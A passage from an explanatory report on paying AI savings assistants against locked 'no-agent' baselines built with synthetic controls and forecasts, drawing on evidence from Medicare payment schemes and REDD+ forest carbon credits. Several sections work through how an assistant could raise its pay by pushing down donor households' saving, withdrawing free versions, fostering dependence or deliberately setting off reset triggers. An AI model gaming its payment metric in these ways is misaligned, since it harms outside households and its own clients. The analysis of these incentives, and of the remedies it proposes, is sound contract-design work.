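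Backdating reduces accuracy somewhat. If the monthly standard deviation is $50, using two months instead of three raises the standard error of the average from $29 to $35. The parties could add an older month to compensate, but older data are less useful for predicting the coming year. In the earlier forecasting example, where the client's underlying saving drifted by $10 a month, ending the data three months sooner raises the error in the twelfth month from about $53 to $56. That seems a small loss if the client is likely to react. The loss is larger for a synthetic control that already has only a short window, because a good match may then be luck.

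A backdated synthetic control can also show whether anyone reacted to the announcement, because the months between then and the start serve as a placebo test. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) ran this kind of check on corrections that users attach to social media posts. It set the treatment time about an hour before the note usually appeared. At the end of that hour, the estimated effect was 1,028 views, with a 95% interval from −341 to 2,397, and the intervals for replies, likes and reposts also included zero. This is reassuring, but the interval for views is too wide to rule out a moderate effect.

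The parties could also start counting the assistant's results from the announcement. Malani and Reif treat changes people make in anticipation of a policy as part of its full effect. On that view, the client's lost $60 is a cost of hiring the assistant, and a rule without a floor would deduct $12 from the assistant's pay. The provider might reasonably object that the client chose to relax.

All this requires a clear announcement date, which can be hard to find, as research on the sanctions against Iran shows. According to *Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks* (2026), earlier studies began the treatment in 2007, after a United Nations resolution in December 2006. The paper uses 2012, when the European Union decided on an oil embargo, and also tries 2010 and 2011. Starting in 2010 keeps reactions to that summer's sanctions out of the pre-treatment period, but the treated period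 then includes Iran's own subsidy reform of December 2010, which changed domestic prices.

A household may also have no clear date when anticipation began. The client might see an advertisement in January, hear a colleague's recommendation in March and sign up in May. If assistants are already common, the client may have expected for years to get one, leaving no recent month free of that expectation. A synthetic control doesn't remove the problem, because weights fitted to the affected months will match the client's altered behaviour. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Impact of New York's Bail Reform* (2021) had to deal with this problem because earlier research had documented anticipation of the reform.

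If the parties can't agree on a date, they could settle for a range of baselines. *Bounds for Treatment Effects in the Presence of Anticipatory Behavior* (2021) gives conditions for calculating upper and lower limits on an effect, but leaves synthetic controls to later work. In the three-month example, suppose the parties agree that anticipation reduced the last month's saving by between $0 and $60, which puts the baseline between $180 and $200. If the client later saves $250, the assistant's fair pay is between $10 and $14 a month.

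### Donors who are waiting for an assistant

Donor groups can also anticipate an assistant. Malani and Reif describe two states whose doctors equally expect a cap on damages, though only one state adopts it. The two states have identical trends before adoption, so the usual check of comparing those trends doesn't reveal the anticipation.

People in a randomised holdout can react to being left out. Suppose the provider promises an assistant next year to everyone the lottery leaves out. If those clients put off sorting out their finances and save $180 instead of $200, the baseline falls and the provider gains $4 a month from each client it serves. The lottery makes the groups comparable before the draw, but it can't stop people from reacting to the result. Not promising the assistant would help, though fewer people might then agree to take part.

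### An incentive to harm the donors

A synthetic control also relies on "no interference", the assumption that the assistant doesn't affect the donors. The weights in the earlier example were ⅔ on group A and ⅓ on group B. If the assistant pushes group A's average saving down by $30, the baseline falls by ⅔ × $30 = $20 and the assistant earns another $4 a month. In general, taking x dollars off donor j's average saving earns the assistant

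k × wⱼ × x

where wⱼ is that donor's weight. A fixed forecast gives the assistant no such reward, because the donors' later savings don't enter it. The formula that protects the client and provider from a recession therefore creates a risk for people who never signed the contract.

With one client, the incentive is weak. If group A contains 500 households, lowering their average saving by $30 costs them a total of $15,000 a month and earns the provider only $4. But a provider with 10,000 clients on the same weights would earn $40,000 a month from the same harm. The danger grows with the number of clients who share a donor group and shrinks as the group gets larger.

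The harm can also be accidental. Suppose the provider's clients buy up all the discounted rail passes in a city, so each client saves $30 more and households in group A save $30 less on average. The baseline falls by $20, and the assistant earns $10 a month for each client instead of $6. The study of damage caps could have a similar problem, since a doctor who moves from a comparison state to a state with a cap lowers the comparison state's count and raises the other state's.

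### Donors who have assistants too

If the donors get similar assistants, the error is in the opposite direction. Suppose an assistant adds $50 to any household's saving. The table shows how the estimated effect of the client's assistant changes as more donor households get assistants, with the same share in both donor groups.

| Donor households with an assistant | Baseline | Client saves | Pay |
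|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $250 | $10 |
| 10% | $205 | $250 | $9 |
| 50% | $225 | $250 | $5 |
| All | $250 | $250 | $0 |

In the last row, a real gain of $50 is measured as zero, so the assistant is paid nothing. The right payment depends on how the contract defines "no agent". If it means a life without AI, the assistant has earned $10. If it means a life without this assistant, the client might have hired an equally good rival, in which case zero is correct. Ashenfelter raises the same question about training when he asks how we know that private employers wouldn't have provided it anyway. The provider will prefer the first definition and the client the second, so they should decide before the lock.

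The problem is worse if one provider serves both the client and the donors. Suppose the donors use its free assistant, which adds $20 to their savings, so the baseline is $220. If the provider withdraws the free version, the baseline falls to $200 and the provider earns another $4 a month from each paying client. The donors are no worse off than they would be without AI, so people may not notice anything wrong.

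A synthetic control can also mask failures in a model that the client and all the donors share. Suppose a bad update leaves every household saving $30 less than it would without AI. The client now saves $170, but so does the synthetic control, and the assistant's pay stays at zero. Against a fixed forecast of $200, the assistant would lose $6 a month. These examples are inferences from the formula, not observations of actual contracts.

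### The shrinking pool of people without AI

As more people use AI, donors become harder to find. METR (2026) ran into this problem while trying to measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. Its first study, with data from early 2025, had found that AI made tasks take 19% longer. In August 2025 it began a second study with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

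More developers than before declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without it. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

Tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, since the missing people and tasks are likely to be those where AI helps most. It also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some developers off. METR still collected data on more than 800 tasks, so The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* overstates the problem when it reports that METR couldn't repeat its study because developers refused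 to participate.

A holdout of savings clients could have the same problem. Suppose half the clients gain $80 a month from the assistant and half gain $20, for an average of $50. If the first half refuse to risk being placed in the holdout by lottery, the measured gain will be $20. A provider paid 20% of the measured gain for every client would then get $4 a month per client instead of $10.

People who lose an assistant they have relied on may do worse than if they had never had one. One developer told METR that doing too much "the old fashioned way" was like crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Similarly, a client who stopped keeping a budget while using the assistant might save only $170 after losing it, but would have saved $200 if they had never had it. Using such clients as the holdout would overpay the provider by $6 a month and reward it for making people dependent.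 METR's evidence is about programmers' willingness to work without AI, so applying it to household saving is speculative.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. A provider could also pay clients to go without the assistant, as long as it doesn't count the payment as saving. If 100 of 1,000 clients go without it, replacing the $480 a year that each loses on average would cost $48,000, or 44% of the $108,000 the provider earns from the other 900. Clients who expect to gain more than the average would want a higher payment.

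### Keeping the comparison clean

Using donors from somewhere the provider doesn't operate reduces contamination, but distant donors may not share the client's economic shocks. If a local recession lowers what the client would save without the agent to $170 and the donors live in another country, the baseline may stay at $200. An assistant that adds $30 then earns nothing, as it would under a fixed forecast. Using distant donors also does little to prevent contamination if they can download a rival assistant.

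Hiding the donor list makes deliberate harm less profitable. Suppose there are 50 possible donor groups and the assistant doesn't know which ones have weight. Because the weights sum to one, they average 1/50. The assistant would then earn an expected 12 cents a month per client by lowering a random group's average saving by $30, compared with $4 for harming group A. Hiding the list doesn't work if the assistant can get the same data and run the weighting method itself. It also doesn't prevent accidental effects.

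An estimator can correct for spillovers if the analyst knows which donors the assistant affects. Let τ be the true gain to the client and γ the assistant's effect on group A. Assuming otherwise perfect matches, the client's measured gain over the baseline is

τ − ⅔γ

To separate the two effects, the analyst also builds a synthetic version of group A. Suppose this is one-quarter the client and three-quarters groups that the assistant doesn't reach. The gap between group A and its synthetic version is

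γ − ¼τ

Adding two-thirds of this gap to the client's measured gain cancels γ and leaves ⅚τ. For example, if the assistant adds $50 to the client's saving and takes $30 from group A's, the client's measured gain is $70 and group A's gap is −$42.50. Then $70 − ⅔ × $42.50 is about $41.67, and dividing by ⅚ gives the correct $50. The assistant therefore no longer gains by harming group A. But the method needs some donors the assistant doesn't affect, and an effect the analyst has missed will still distort the baseline.

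Monitoring can help find those effects. Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida note that when only a few donors have weight, the size and direction of the bias are easier to judge if one of them is affected. The contract could replace any donor group once more than 10% of its households have an assistant, which in the example would limit the underpayment to about $1 a month. The parties should fix that rule and the replacement groups in advance. Bank records will show paid subscriptions but not free assistants. Replacing groups as they adopt AI will also gradually leave households that avoid it, and they may manage money differently from the client.

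An analyst who uses data from before AI was widespread doesn't need to find untreated people today. The analyst could use records from, say, 2015 to 2019 to estimate how household saving changes with unemployment and prices, fix that relationship, and then enter the official figures each month to calculate the baseline. One provider can hardly move the national unemployment rate, so it would have little chance of manipulating the baseline. But if AI changes the whole economy, the official figures will include its effects, and the old relationship may no longer hold.

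## What if the model of the world without the agent is wrong?

A baseline can be far off even if nobody has distorted the reference window and the agent hasn't affected any of the donors, because the formula may poorly describe how the client would have saved without the agent. This is called misspecification. Locking the baseline makes the error last until the contract ends. If the baseline is $40 too low, an idle assistant collects $8 a month, and if it is $40 too high, an assistant that adds $40 a month earns nothing.

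### Shocks that the reference window didn't contain

Suppose the client has a variable-rate mortgage and most of the donors don't. While interest rates stay flat, the difference doesn't affect anyone's saving, so a mixture of donors can match the client's saving perfectly without matching the debt. If rates rise after the lock, the client's saving falls but the baseline hardly changes.

*Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks* uses the term "silent factor" for one that is almost invisible before the treatment and active afterwards. In its study of the 2012 sanctions on Iran, the factor is the price of oil. Oil prices rose through the 2000s along with incomes in most emerging economies, so a country that depended on oil looked the same in the data as one that was simply growing fast. The synthetic Iran matched Iran's real income per head before 2012 to within about 1.4%, but its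 oil revenue as a share of the economy was 15.5 percentage points lower than Iran's. Two years after the sanctions, the oil price fell by more than half. The standard estimate is that sanctions cut income per head by 12% in 2012–15 and by 8% after that. The 12% estimate holds under every adjustment for oil, but the 8% effect disappears, and the paper concludes that these comparison countries can't be used to estimate the long-run effect.

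The paper also gives a limit on how large such errors can be. If η is the typical mismatch in the reference window, leaving out luck, the average error in month t is at most

κₜ × η

where κₜ measures how far conditions in that month have moved from those in the window. With four shared factors, κ is typically about 2 within the window, so a $5 mismatch can cause an error of up to $10. If κ rises to 10, the same mismatch can cause an error of $50. In the Iranian data, κ passes 3.5 in 2012 and reaches 31 by 2024.

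The remedy is to measure the exposure before the lock and match on it. This works only if the client's exposure is within the donors' range. Suppose the client owes $200,000 at a variable rate and no donor group averages more than $150,000. Every mixture owes at least $50,000 less than the client. If rates rise by one percentage point, the client's payments go up by at least $42 a month more than the mixture's, and the assistant loses at least $8 a month. An analyst can correct for this by using the donors to estimate how much each extra dollar of debt changes saving. That requires some donors with larger mortgages than the client's, even if they differ too much in other ways to receive any weight.

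### Errors that build up over time

A forecast that is right when it is locked can still go out of date. In the earlier forecasting example, monthly noise had a standard deviation of $40 and the client's underlying saving drifted by $10 a month. The noise mostly cancels over a contract, but the drift doesn't. The table shows the standard deviation of the error in the average monthly baseline, assuming the forecaster knows the underlying level at the lock.

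| Length of contract | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the average baseline | $26 | $23 | $24 | $30 | $36 |

Contracts of six months and a year are about equally accurate. Shorter ones suffer from noise and longer ones from drift.

### Why a longer window may not help

A synthetic control rarely matches the client exactly. Ferman and Pinto (2021), in *Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Pre-Treatment Fit*, show that this generally biases the estimate when the decision to take the treatment is related to unobserved factors, however long the window is. They use the linear factor model introduced earlier, but leave out the recorded traits and add cⱼ, the household's usual level of saving:

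cⱼ + δₜ + λₜμⱼ + εⱼₜ

Suppose λₜ stands for conditions in one industry and μⱼ for how strongly they affect the household. With one factor like this, as the window grows, the weights approach those that minimise

(c₀ − Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ)² + Ω(μ₀ − Σⱼ wⱼμⱼ)² + σ²(1 + Σⱼ wⱼ²)

where the subscript 0 stands for the client, Ω is the variance of the factor and σ² the variance of luck. The first two terms are small when the mixture resembles the client. The last is small when the weight is spread over many donors, because their luck then averages out. The formula therefore gives up some resemblance to get a less noisy mixture.

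Suppose two donor households each usually save as much as the client. The first is as exposed to the industry as the client is (μ = 1), and the second isn't exposed at all (μ = 0). The correct weight on the first is 1, but if Ω and σ² are equal, the formula gives it only ⅔, even with a century of data. Suppose also that people in this industry tend to hire assistants when business is picking up. The client's saving would have risen by $60 anyway, but the baseline rises by only $40, so an idle assistant earns $4 a month. If the timing of hiring were unrelated to how the industry was doing, the errors would average zero.

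The bias shrinks when chance matters less, which is another reason to use large groups as donors. A short window doesn't solve the problem, because the weights may then fit chance fluctuations. Ferman and Pinto point out that a longer window can make things worse if older data follow a different pattern. For example, if the client bought a house two years ago, data from before the purchase would pull the weights towards renters.

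### Mixing donors who are unlike the client

The factor model is linear, and real saving may not be. The student thesis *Why Synthetic Control estimators are biased and what to do about it* (Engelbrektson, 2021) gives a small example that carries over to household saving. Suppose saving rises with the square of income, so that households earning $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000 a month save $50, $200 and $450. The client is the middle household. Averaging the other two matches the client's income exactly but gives a baseline of $250 in saving. An assistant that raises the client's saving by $50 a month would get no credit against this baseline.

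Chance can hide the problem. Suppose the client and the poorer household each save $50 more than usual, while the richer one saves $50 less. The client then saves $250, the poorer household $100 and the richer one $400, so the equal mixture matches the client's income and saving exactly. When all three return to their usual saving, the client saves $200 but the baseline is still $250.

The penalised version, from Abadie and L’Hour (2021), in *A Penalized Synthetic Control Estimator for Disaggregated Data*, discourages such mixtures. If X₁ lists the client's predictors and Xⱼ those of donor j, it minimises

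‖X₁ − Σⱼ wⱼXⱼ‖² + ρ Σⱼ wⱼ‖X₁ − Xⱼ‖²

The first term is the mismatch between the client and the whole mixture of donors. The second penalizes each donor's distance from the client. With ρ = 0 this is an ordinary synthetic control. As ρ grows it turns into a nearest match, so the estimate depends on chance events in one household. The penalty also helps only if some donors are close to the client. It can't help in the example because the two donors are equally far away.

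### Correcting for a poor match

The demeaned version, mentioned earlier, adds a constant to the mixture so that differences in usual saving don't matter. It is still biased if the factors the weights fail to match behave differently, on average, after the start. Ferman and Pinto prove that if conditions stay stable and the window is long, its expected squared error is no larger than that of difference-in-differences. They also suggest comparing the two methods, since a large gap between their results is a sign that both are biased. The parties can make this comparison in the blank months before the lock.

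The augmented version, from Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein (2020), in *The Augmented Synthetic Control Method*, estimates the error due to a poor match and adds it to the baseline:

Bₜ = Σⱼ wⱼDⱼₜ + (m₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼmⱼₜ)

Here m is each household's saving as predicted from its past, with the subscript 1 for the client. Suppose the client saves $300, the closest match is group B at $240, and among the donors each extra dollar of past saving goes with 90 cents of extra saving now. The correction is then 0.9 × $60 = $54. In a recession that costs everyone $30, group B saves $210 and the baseline is $264, which is $6 below the $270 the client would have saved. Without the correction, the baseline would be $60 too low. But no donor saves $300, so the correction relies on the 90-cent relationship continuing beyond the donors' range. Ben-Michael and colleagues limit this risk with a penalty that keeps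 the final weights, some of which can be negative, close to the original ones.

The targeted method of Wang and colleagues keeps the baseline within the range of the donors' savings. It starts from ordinary weights, predicts each donor's saving with a machine-learning model, and computes the residual Sⱼ, the donor's actual saving minus the prediction. It then multiplies each weight by exp(εSⱼ), rescales the weights to sum to one, and chooses ε so that the weighted residuals add up to zero. Suppose the model predicts $180 for group A and $240 for group B, but they save $165 and $255. The weights of ⅔ and ⅓ become ½ and ½, and the baseline rises from $195 to $210. With only two donors, this correction isn't worth the loss of fit, since the new mixture averaged $210 in the reference window and the client averaged $200. With many donors, the change should be smaller.

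It isn't clear which correction is best. Ben-Michael and colleagues report large gains from the augmented version in their own simulations. But in one of Wang and colleagues' tests, it had an error of 1.111, compared with 0.922 for an ordinary synthetic control and 0.892 for the targeted method. The last two are too close to separate with five runs and standard errors of about 0.14. The targeted method did much better on yes-or-no outcomes, with an error of 0.423 compared with 0.706. Its inventors have not proved how the estimator itself behaves in large samples.

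These methods are also harder to lock into a contract. The augmented and targeted versions normally use the donors' results from after the start, so the parties can lock the code but not the final weights. The same is true of the method in *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026), which also weights the earlier months by how well they predict the donors' later results. If the assistant affects a donor, it can therefore change the weights as well as that donor's saving. The parties could estimate the 90 cents from earlier years and lock it, but that estimate might be out of date.

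### Which predictors to lock

Matching on many past months of saving leaves less room for picking a favourable formula, as an earlier section explained. But if every past outcome is a separate predictor, all the other predictors become irrelevant, as Kaul, Klößner and colleagues (2015) prove in *Synthetic Control Methods*. The computer chooses the importance of each predictor so that the mixture matches past saving as closely as possible. With every past month included, letting income or job type influence the mixture can only worsen that match, so the best mixture ignores them. The software may still print a positive importance for income, because different sets of importance values can give the same mixture.

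Kaul and colleagues reanalysed a study of countries that had opened up their economies. When they used every past year's income per head as a predictor, liberalisation seemed to have made Guinea-Bissau poorer. The effect almost vanished when they used only the average of past income, which allowed investment and democracy to count too, though both versions matched past income about equally well. For Gambia, they got three different answers depending on whether they used all the past values, their average or just the last one.

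Ignoring the other predictors can be reasonable, because a long record of saving may capture unrecorded traits, such as job security, better than they do. Kaul and colleagues suggest computing the estimate both ways. If the two baselines agree in the blank months, the parties can lock the one that uses every past month. If they disagree, the parties must decide which recorded traits matter and set their importance by hand, since the proof applies only when the computer chooses it.

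Analysts shouldn't pick whichever version fits the reference window best. Pickett, Hill and Cowan (2026), in *Synthetic Control Misconceptions*, found in simulations based on Alaskan data that a close match before the treatment was a poor guide to which version to use. Errors in blank months are a fairer test. The way predictors are coded can also matter. With a three-way category such as job type, analysts usually leave one group out. In an example from Pickett and colleagues, another predictor gets 28%, 46% or 25% of the total importance, depending on which group is omitted. In ordinary regression, this choice wouldn't change the predictions. The lock should therefore name the omitted group.

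### When the provider chooses its clients

Suppose the errors average zero across all possible clients. This was true of the school electricity baselines described earlier, after trimming, and it protects a client pool only if the provider has to take everyone. If baseline errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $50 and the provider accepts only clients whose baselines are too low, the average error among its clients is

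$50 × √(2/π) ≈ $40

An idle assistant then collects about $8 a month, or $96 a year, from each of them. The provider doesn't need to know the errors exactly. If it accepts clients using a guess whose correlation with the true error is ½, the average error is $20 and the idle assistant still collects $4 a month.

Selection also keeps people from getting assistants that would help them. Suppose the assistant adds $50 for everyone and costs nothing to run, and the provider turns away clients on whom it would lose money. The provider rejects the 16% whose baselines are more than $50 too high, and its average pay from the rest is $12.88 a month instead of $10.

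Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, began paying some hospitals one preset price for each hip or knee replacement, including the following 90 days of care. It based the price on claims from three earlier years, minus a small discount. A hospital kept the difference if the care cost less and paid if it cost more, so hospitals gained from a baseline that was too high. From April 2016 the scheme was compulsory in 67 randomly chosen metropolitan areas. After two years Medicare made it voluntary in half of them, and about three-quarters of the affected hospitals left.

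Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary Regulation*, estimate that the scheme saved about $250 on an episode of care that would otherwise have cost about $25,000. But the standard deviation of hospitals' usual costs was about $5,000, 20 times the saving, and the preset prices captured little of this variation. Whether a hospital stayed in the scheme depended mainly on whether its price was generous. Hospitals that had cut costs more were also more likely to stay, as a buyer would want, but this effect was small. Einav and colleagues conclude that the voluntary scheme was still modestly better than the old payment system, although it paid hospitals money that produced no savings.

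*Inducing Participation and Performance Using Financial Incentives* finds a similar pattern in a voluntary Medicare scheme for surgery. Hospitals that stood to gain more under the payment formula were more likely to join. But the hospitals drawn in by the money also saved more than the average participant, so providers that respond strongly to a generous baseline may also respond strongly to incentives in general.

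An AI provider could be required to accept every client in a defined pool, such as all the members of a credit union. Alternatively, the parties could draw the randomised holdout after the provider has accepted its clients. The held-out clients would then have the same $40 average error as the others. If the contract corrects everyone's baseline by that average, as suggested earlier, the provider would gain nothing on average by picking clients with low baselines, because the more it did so, the larger the correction would be. This follows from the arithmetic, but nobody seems to have tried it with AI agents.

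### Correcting a baseline after the lock

If the parties discover in April that the baseline is $40 too low, they can keep it and overpay until the contract ends, or they can allow corrections, which again gives the assistant a chance to influence the baseline.

The triggers described earlier are the safest kind of correction, as long as the assistant can't set them off. Suppose the contract resets the baseline whenever the client's saving falls more than $50 below it. The assistant can let saving fall by $60 in the first month, which costs it $12, and then collect an extra $12 in each of the other 11 months. It can't set off a trigger based on interest rates. In the mortgage example, the contract could lower the baseline by $42 for each point that rates rise and raise it by $42 for each point they fall. More generally, the custodian can calculate the warning statistic in *Synthetic Control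 under Out-of-Span Common Shocks* from the shock and the donors' data, without using the client's saving after the start. But triggers cover only the events the parties thought of, which probably don't include a divorce.

An outside arbiter can deal with the divorce, but can't observe the no-agent outcome either. If the arbiter's estimate is as inaccurate as the locked one, with independent errors of $50, replacing the locked baseline doesn't reduce the error, while averaging the two cuts it to about $35. The provider also has far more reason to lobby the arbiter than any one client does, because a ruling that lowers baselines by $10 is worth $24,000 a year to a provider with 1,000 clients and costs each client $24. It would help if the arbiter couldn't see the client's results since the start, and reviewed every divorce or job loss, not only those somebody complains about.

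The parties can limit what a baseline error costs instead of correcting the baseline. A cap limits the payment in either direction. An unpaid band applies the earlier threshold on both sides of the baseline, so the parties pay only for the part of a difference that falls outside the band. The table assumes errors that last all year, with a standard deviation of $50. The idle assistant has only clients whose baselines are too low, and the useful one adds $50 a month for clients of every kind. In the last column, the share and the cap rise together until the useful assistant earns $10 again.

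| Rule | Idle, chosen clients | Adds $50, all clients | Idle, after raising the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $7.98 | $10.00 | $7.98 |
| Cap of $10 a month | $6.31 | $6.10 | $10.36 |
| Unpaid band of $20 either side | $4.61 | $7.32 | $6.30 |
| Unpaid band of $50 either side | $1.67 | $3.90 | $4.27 |

The cap prevents very large overpayments to one provider for one client, but it takes more from the useful assistant than from the idle one. The bands do better because most errors are small. However, the wider band needs a share of about 51%, and an assistant inside it earns nothing for saving an extra dollar.

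Short contracts limit how long a wrong baseline stays in use. In the earlier forecasting example, going from three years to one cuts the error from $36 to $24, while going from a year to six months barely reduces it further. But each renewal also lets the provider drop the clients whose baselines are too high, which it can identify much better after a year of results. A one-year contract therefore works better if the provider must offer renewal to all its clients or to none of them.

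## What happened when forest projects were paid against baselines fixed in advance?

Forest conservation projects under a scheme called REDD+ (Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and forest Degradation) have sold carbon credits on a large scale against baselines fixed in advance, and satellite records let researchers check many of the results. A developer protects a tropical forest that people would otherwise have partly cleared, and sells one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) reports that these projects supplied two-thirds of the 227.7 million land-use credits traded outside agriculture in 2021.

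The early projects earned credits in four steps.

1. The developer chose one of several methods approved by Verra, the organisation that runs the Verified Carbon Standard.
2. The developer picked a reference area, which was supposed to face the same pressures as the project, and measured how quickly people had cleared it in the past.
3. A model turned that history into a forecast of how much forest the project area would lose without the project. Depending on the method, the model could be a historical average, a trend line or a simulation.
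4. The developer later measured the actual loss and received credits for the shortfall.

This is a fixed forecast, in the terms used for the savings assistant, and it usually stayed in force for ten years. Suppose a forest is forecast to lose 1,000 hectares a year, and with the project it loses 200. The developer gets credits for 800 hectares. If the forest would have lost only 400 hectares without the project, the project saved 200, and buyers have paid for four times as much. As with the paper mill's electricity, the seller gains from a baseline that is too high.

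### How much the projects overclaimed

*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared the claims of 44 projects with six independent evaluations. Each evaluation measured clearing in the project's forest and, over the same years, in forest that had no project but was similar before the project began.

Most of the projects seem to have reduced deforestation somewhat. In 36 of the 44, people cleared less forest than in the comparison areas, although the difference was statistically significant in only 12. The other eight lost more forest than their comparison areas, and the difference was statistically significant in one.

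Together, the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the independent estimates support (95% interval 5.4 to 26.5). The average of the individual projects' ratios was 4.1 (2.7 to 7.0). The combined ratio is higher because a few very large sellers overclaimed the most. Without the nine biggest, it falls to about 4.0. The average slightly understates the overclaiming because it leaves out the eight projects with no estimated benefit, for which a ratio is meaningless. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, claimed less than they had achieved.

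At a ratio of 4.1, an assistant that adds $50 a month to a client's savings would bill for $205 and earn $41 instead of $10.

### The evaluations behind the comparison

The earliest of the six evaluations, led by West in 2020, used synthetic controls to study 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon. Mongabay's *REDD+ carbon and deforestation cuts in Amazon overestimated* (2020) reports that the evaluation found the projects had seriously overstated their results.

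West and colleagues then applied the method to projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. In the preprint, six of the 26 sites that passed their checks showed some evidence of reduced deforestation; in the published version, eight did. For the 18 projects with enough public data, the developers' baselines implied up to 89 million credits by 2020. Replacing those baselines with synthetic controls left only 5.5 million credits (6.2%).

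In *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the penalised synthetic control described earlier to assess 52 projects in 12 countries. iDiv, a German research centre where one of the team works, reported the results. Of 66 project units, 21 had significantly less deforestation than their controls and 11 had more. In Colombia, most projects had claimed a deforestation threat more than ten times as large as the researchers estimated. The team concluded that avoided deforestation backed only 13.2% of tradable credits.

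These studies don't independently confirm the 10.7 figure, because Swinfield and colleagues calculated it partly from them. West also co-authored the newer paper, and the evaluations cover many of the same forests. Each project's reported interval reflects how much the evaluations disagree, so an error they all share wouldn't widen it.

### The dispute over the comparison forests

Verra and several researchers rejected the 2023 study. Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) objects that it covered only 24 of 93 registered projects and treated synthetic controls as the truth, although nobody can observe what would have happened without a project. West et al. had placed 1,000 circles at random across each country and built each control from between one and nine of them. Some projects on Colombia's Pacific coast had controls in the Amazon and the Andes. Verra also points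 out that choosing and weighting controls requires many decisions, so an evaluator can cherry-pick too.

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, examined how individual projects were matched to comparison areas. One project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protects dense rainforest, but savanna dominates three of its four comparison areas, and the fourth is more than 600 km away. The project was meant to stop logging in a concession that covered its whole area, but none of the comparison areas lay inside a logging concession. When Mitchard and colleagues applied two stricter tests of how well the controls had tracked the projects beforehand, 24 of 30 failed at least one. Removing one filter from the method reversed the result for seven projects. One in Colombia went from losing 7,000 hectares less than its control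 to losing 2,500 hectares more.

They also criticised the satellite map, called Global Forest Change. Suppose a map detects a fraction R of real clearing and wrongly marks a fraction F of standing forest as cleared. If these rates are the same inside and outside the project, then

measured benefit = (R − F) × true benefit

In a study of drier African woodland, R was 0.19 and F was 0.08, so the map would have shown only 11% of a project's benefit. For wet tropical forest, the map's makers report an R of 0.83 and an F of 0.002, so it would miss about 17% of the benefit. This is a serious objection to the African results, but a 17% correction can't explain most of the gap in the rainforests. Mitchard and colleagues also found two calculation errors in the study that estimated the share of genuine credits. Correcting both raises that share from 6.1% to 9.8%, which they acknowledge is still far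 from 100%.

The criticism of the matching seems right for several projects, and it casts more doubt on the results for particular forests than on the general finding, because other evaluations matched forests differently. Mitchard and colleagues suggested comparing small patches of land instead of whole circles. *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* had already done this for 40 projects and found that they cut deforestation by 47% in their first five years. That result is much more favorable to the projects, but the reductions were small in absolute terms because these forests weren't losing much to begin with.

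Swinfield and colleagues used 36 projects to test the complaint that global maps miss clearing that developers' own maps detect. Contrary to that complaint, a European Union map showed more deforestation inside the projects than the developers' maps did, with a median of 0.26% a year compared with 0.17%. Under a stricter definition of deforestation, the difference was no longer significant. However, the comparison covers only the projects themselves, because developers rarely reported past clearing in their reference areas. It also used a different map from the one that Mitchard and colleagues had criticised, which both the 2023 study and Tang and colleagues used.

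Another objection is that outsiders miss local threats, such as a dispute over who owns the land. If developers choose forests that face such threats, the comparison areas will be too safe, and the evaluations will underestimate what the projects achieved. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, found that the claims they had for 23 projects added up to 3.9 times their own estimates. They calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain this gap. The strongest factor they could observe was accessibility, measured by travel time to the nearest town.

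| Strength of the hidden factor | Projects whose claims it would justify | Projects that would still have overclaimed |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden factor | 5 | 18 |
| As strong as accessibility | 10 | 13 |
| Twice as strong | 15 | 8 |
| Three times as strong | 17 | 6 |

Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues think a factor twice as strong is implausible, and say that nobody has proposed one. Their judgment is reasonable, but such a factor would justify most of the projects, so the title is stronger than the table supports. This study is also one of the six in the synthesis.

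Both sides have some interest in the outcome. One of the rebuttal's authors sat on a Verra advisory group, and several of the synthesis's authors founded or oversee Canopy PACT, a charity that supports methods for certifying credits after the fact.

### A test on forests without projects

Rau, Holland and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening the integrity of REDD+ credits*, ran placebo tests in 27 forest areas in South America, Africa and Southeast Asia. The areas had no project but were similar in size and remoteness to real ones, and the researchers treated each as if a project had started there in 2011. They predicted the yearly deforestation rate from 2011 to 2021 in four ways. Three were forecasts that used only earlier data. For the fourth, they used records up to 2011 to match each area to similar forest, then measured deforestation there over the next ten years.

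| Source of the baseline | Average error (percentage points a year) | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| The area's own past rate | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Past rate in similar forest nearby | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Past rate in forest that had earlier been in a similar state | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Matched forest, measured after 2011 | 0.48 | 0.85 |

A fit of 1 means every prediction was right, and 0 means the method did no better than predicting the overall average for every area. The last two rows use the same matching criteria and differ only in the period they cover, so most of the improvement probably comes from the later data. Rau and colleagues tested only one starting year, and they don't claim that every after-the-fact method beats every forecast.

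All three forecasts predicted too little deforestation on average, possibly because clearing accelerated after 2011. A developer who had used them honestly would, on average, have received too few credits. The real projects' baselines mostly predicted too much deforestation, so the difficulty of forecasting can't fully explain their errors.

### Where the excess came from

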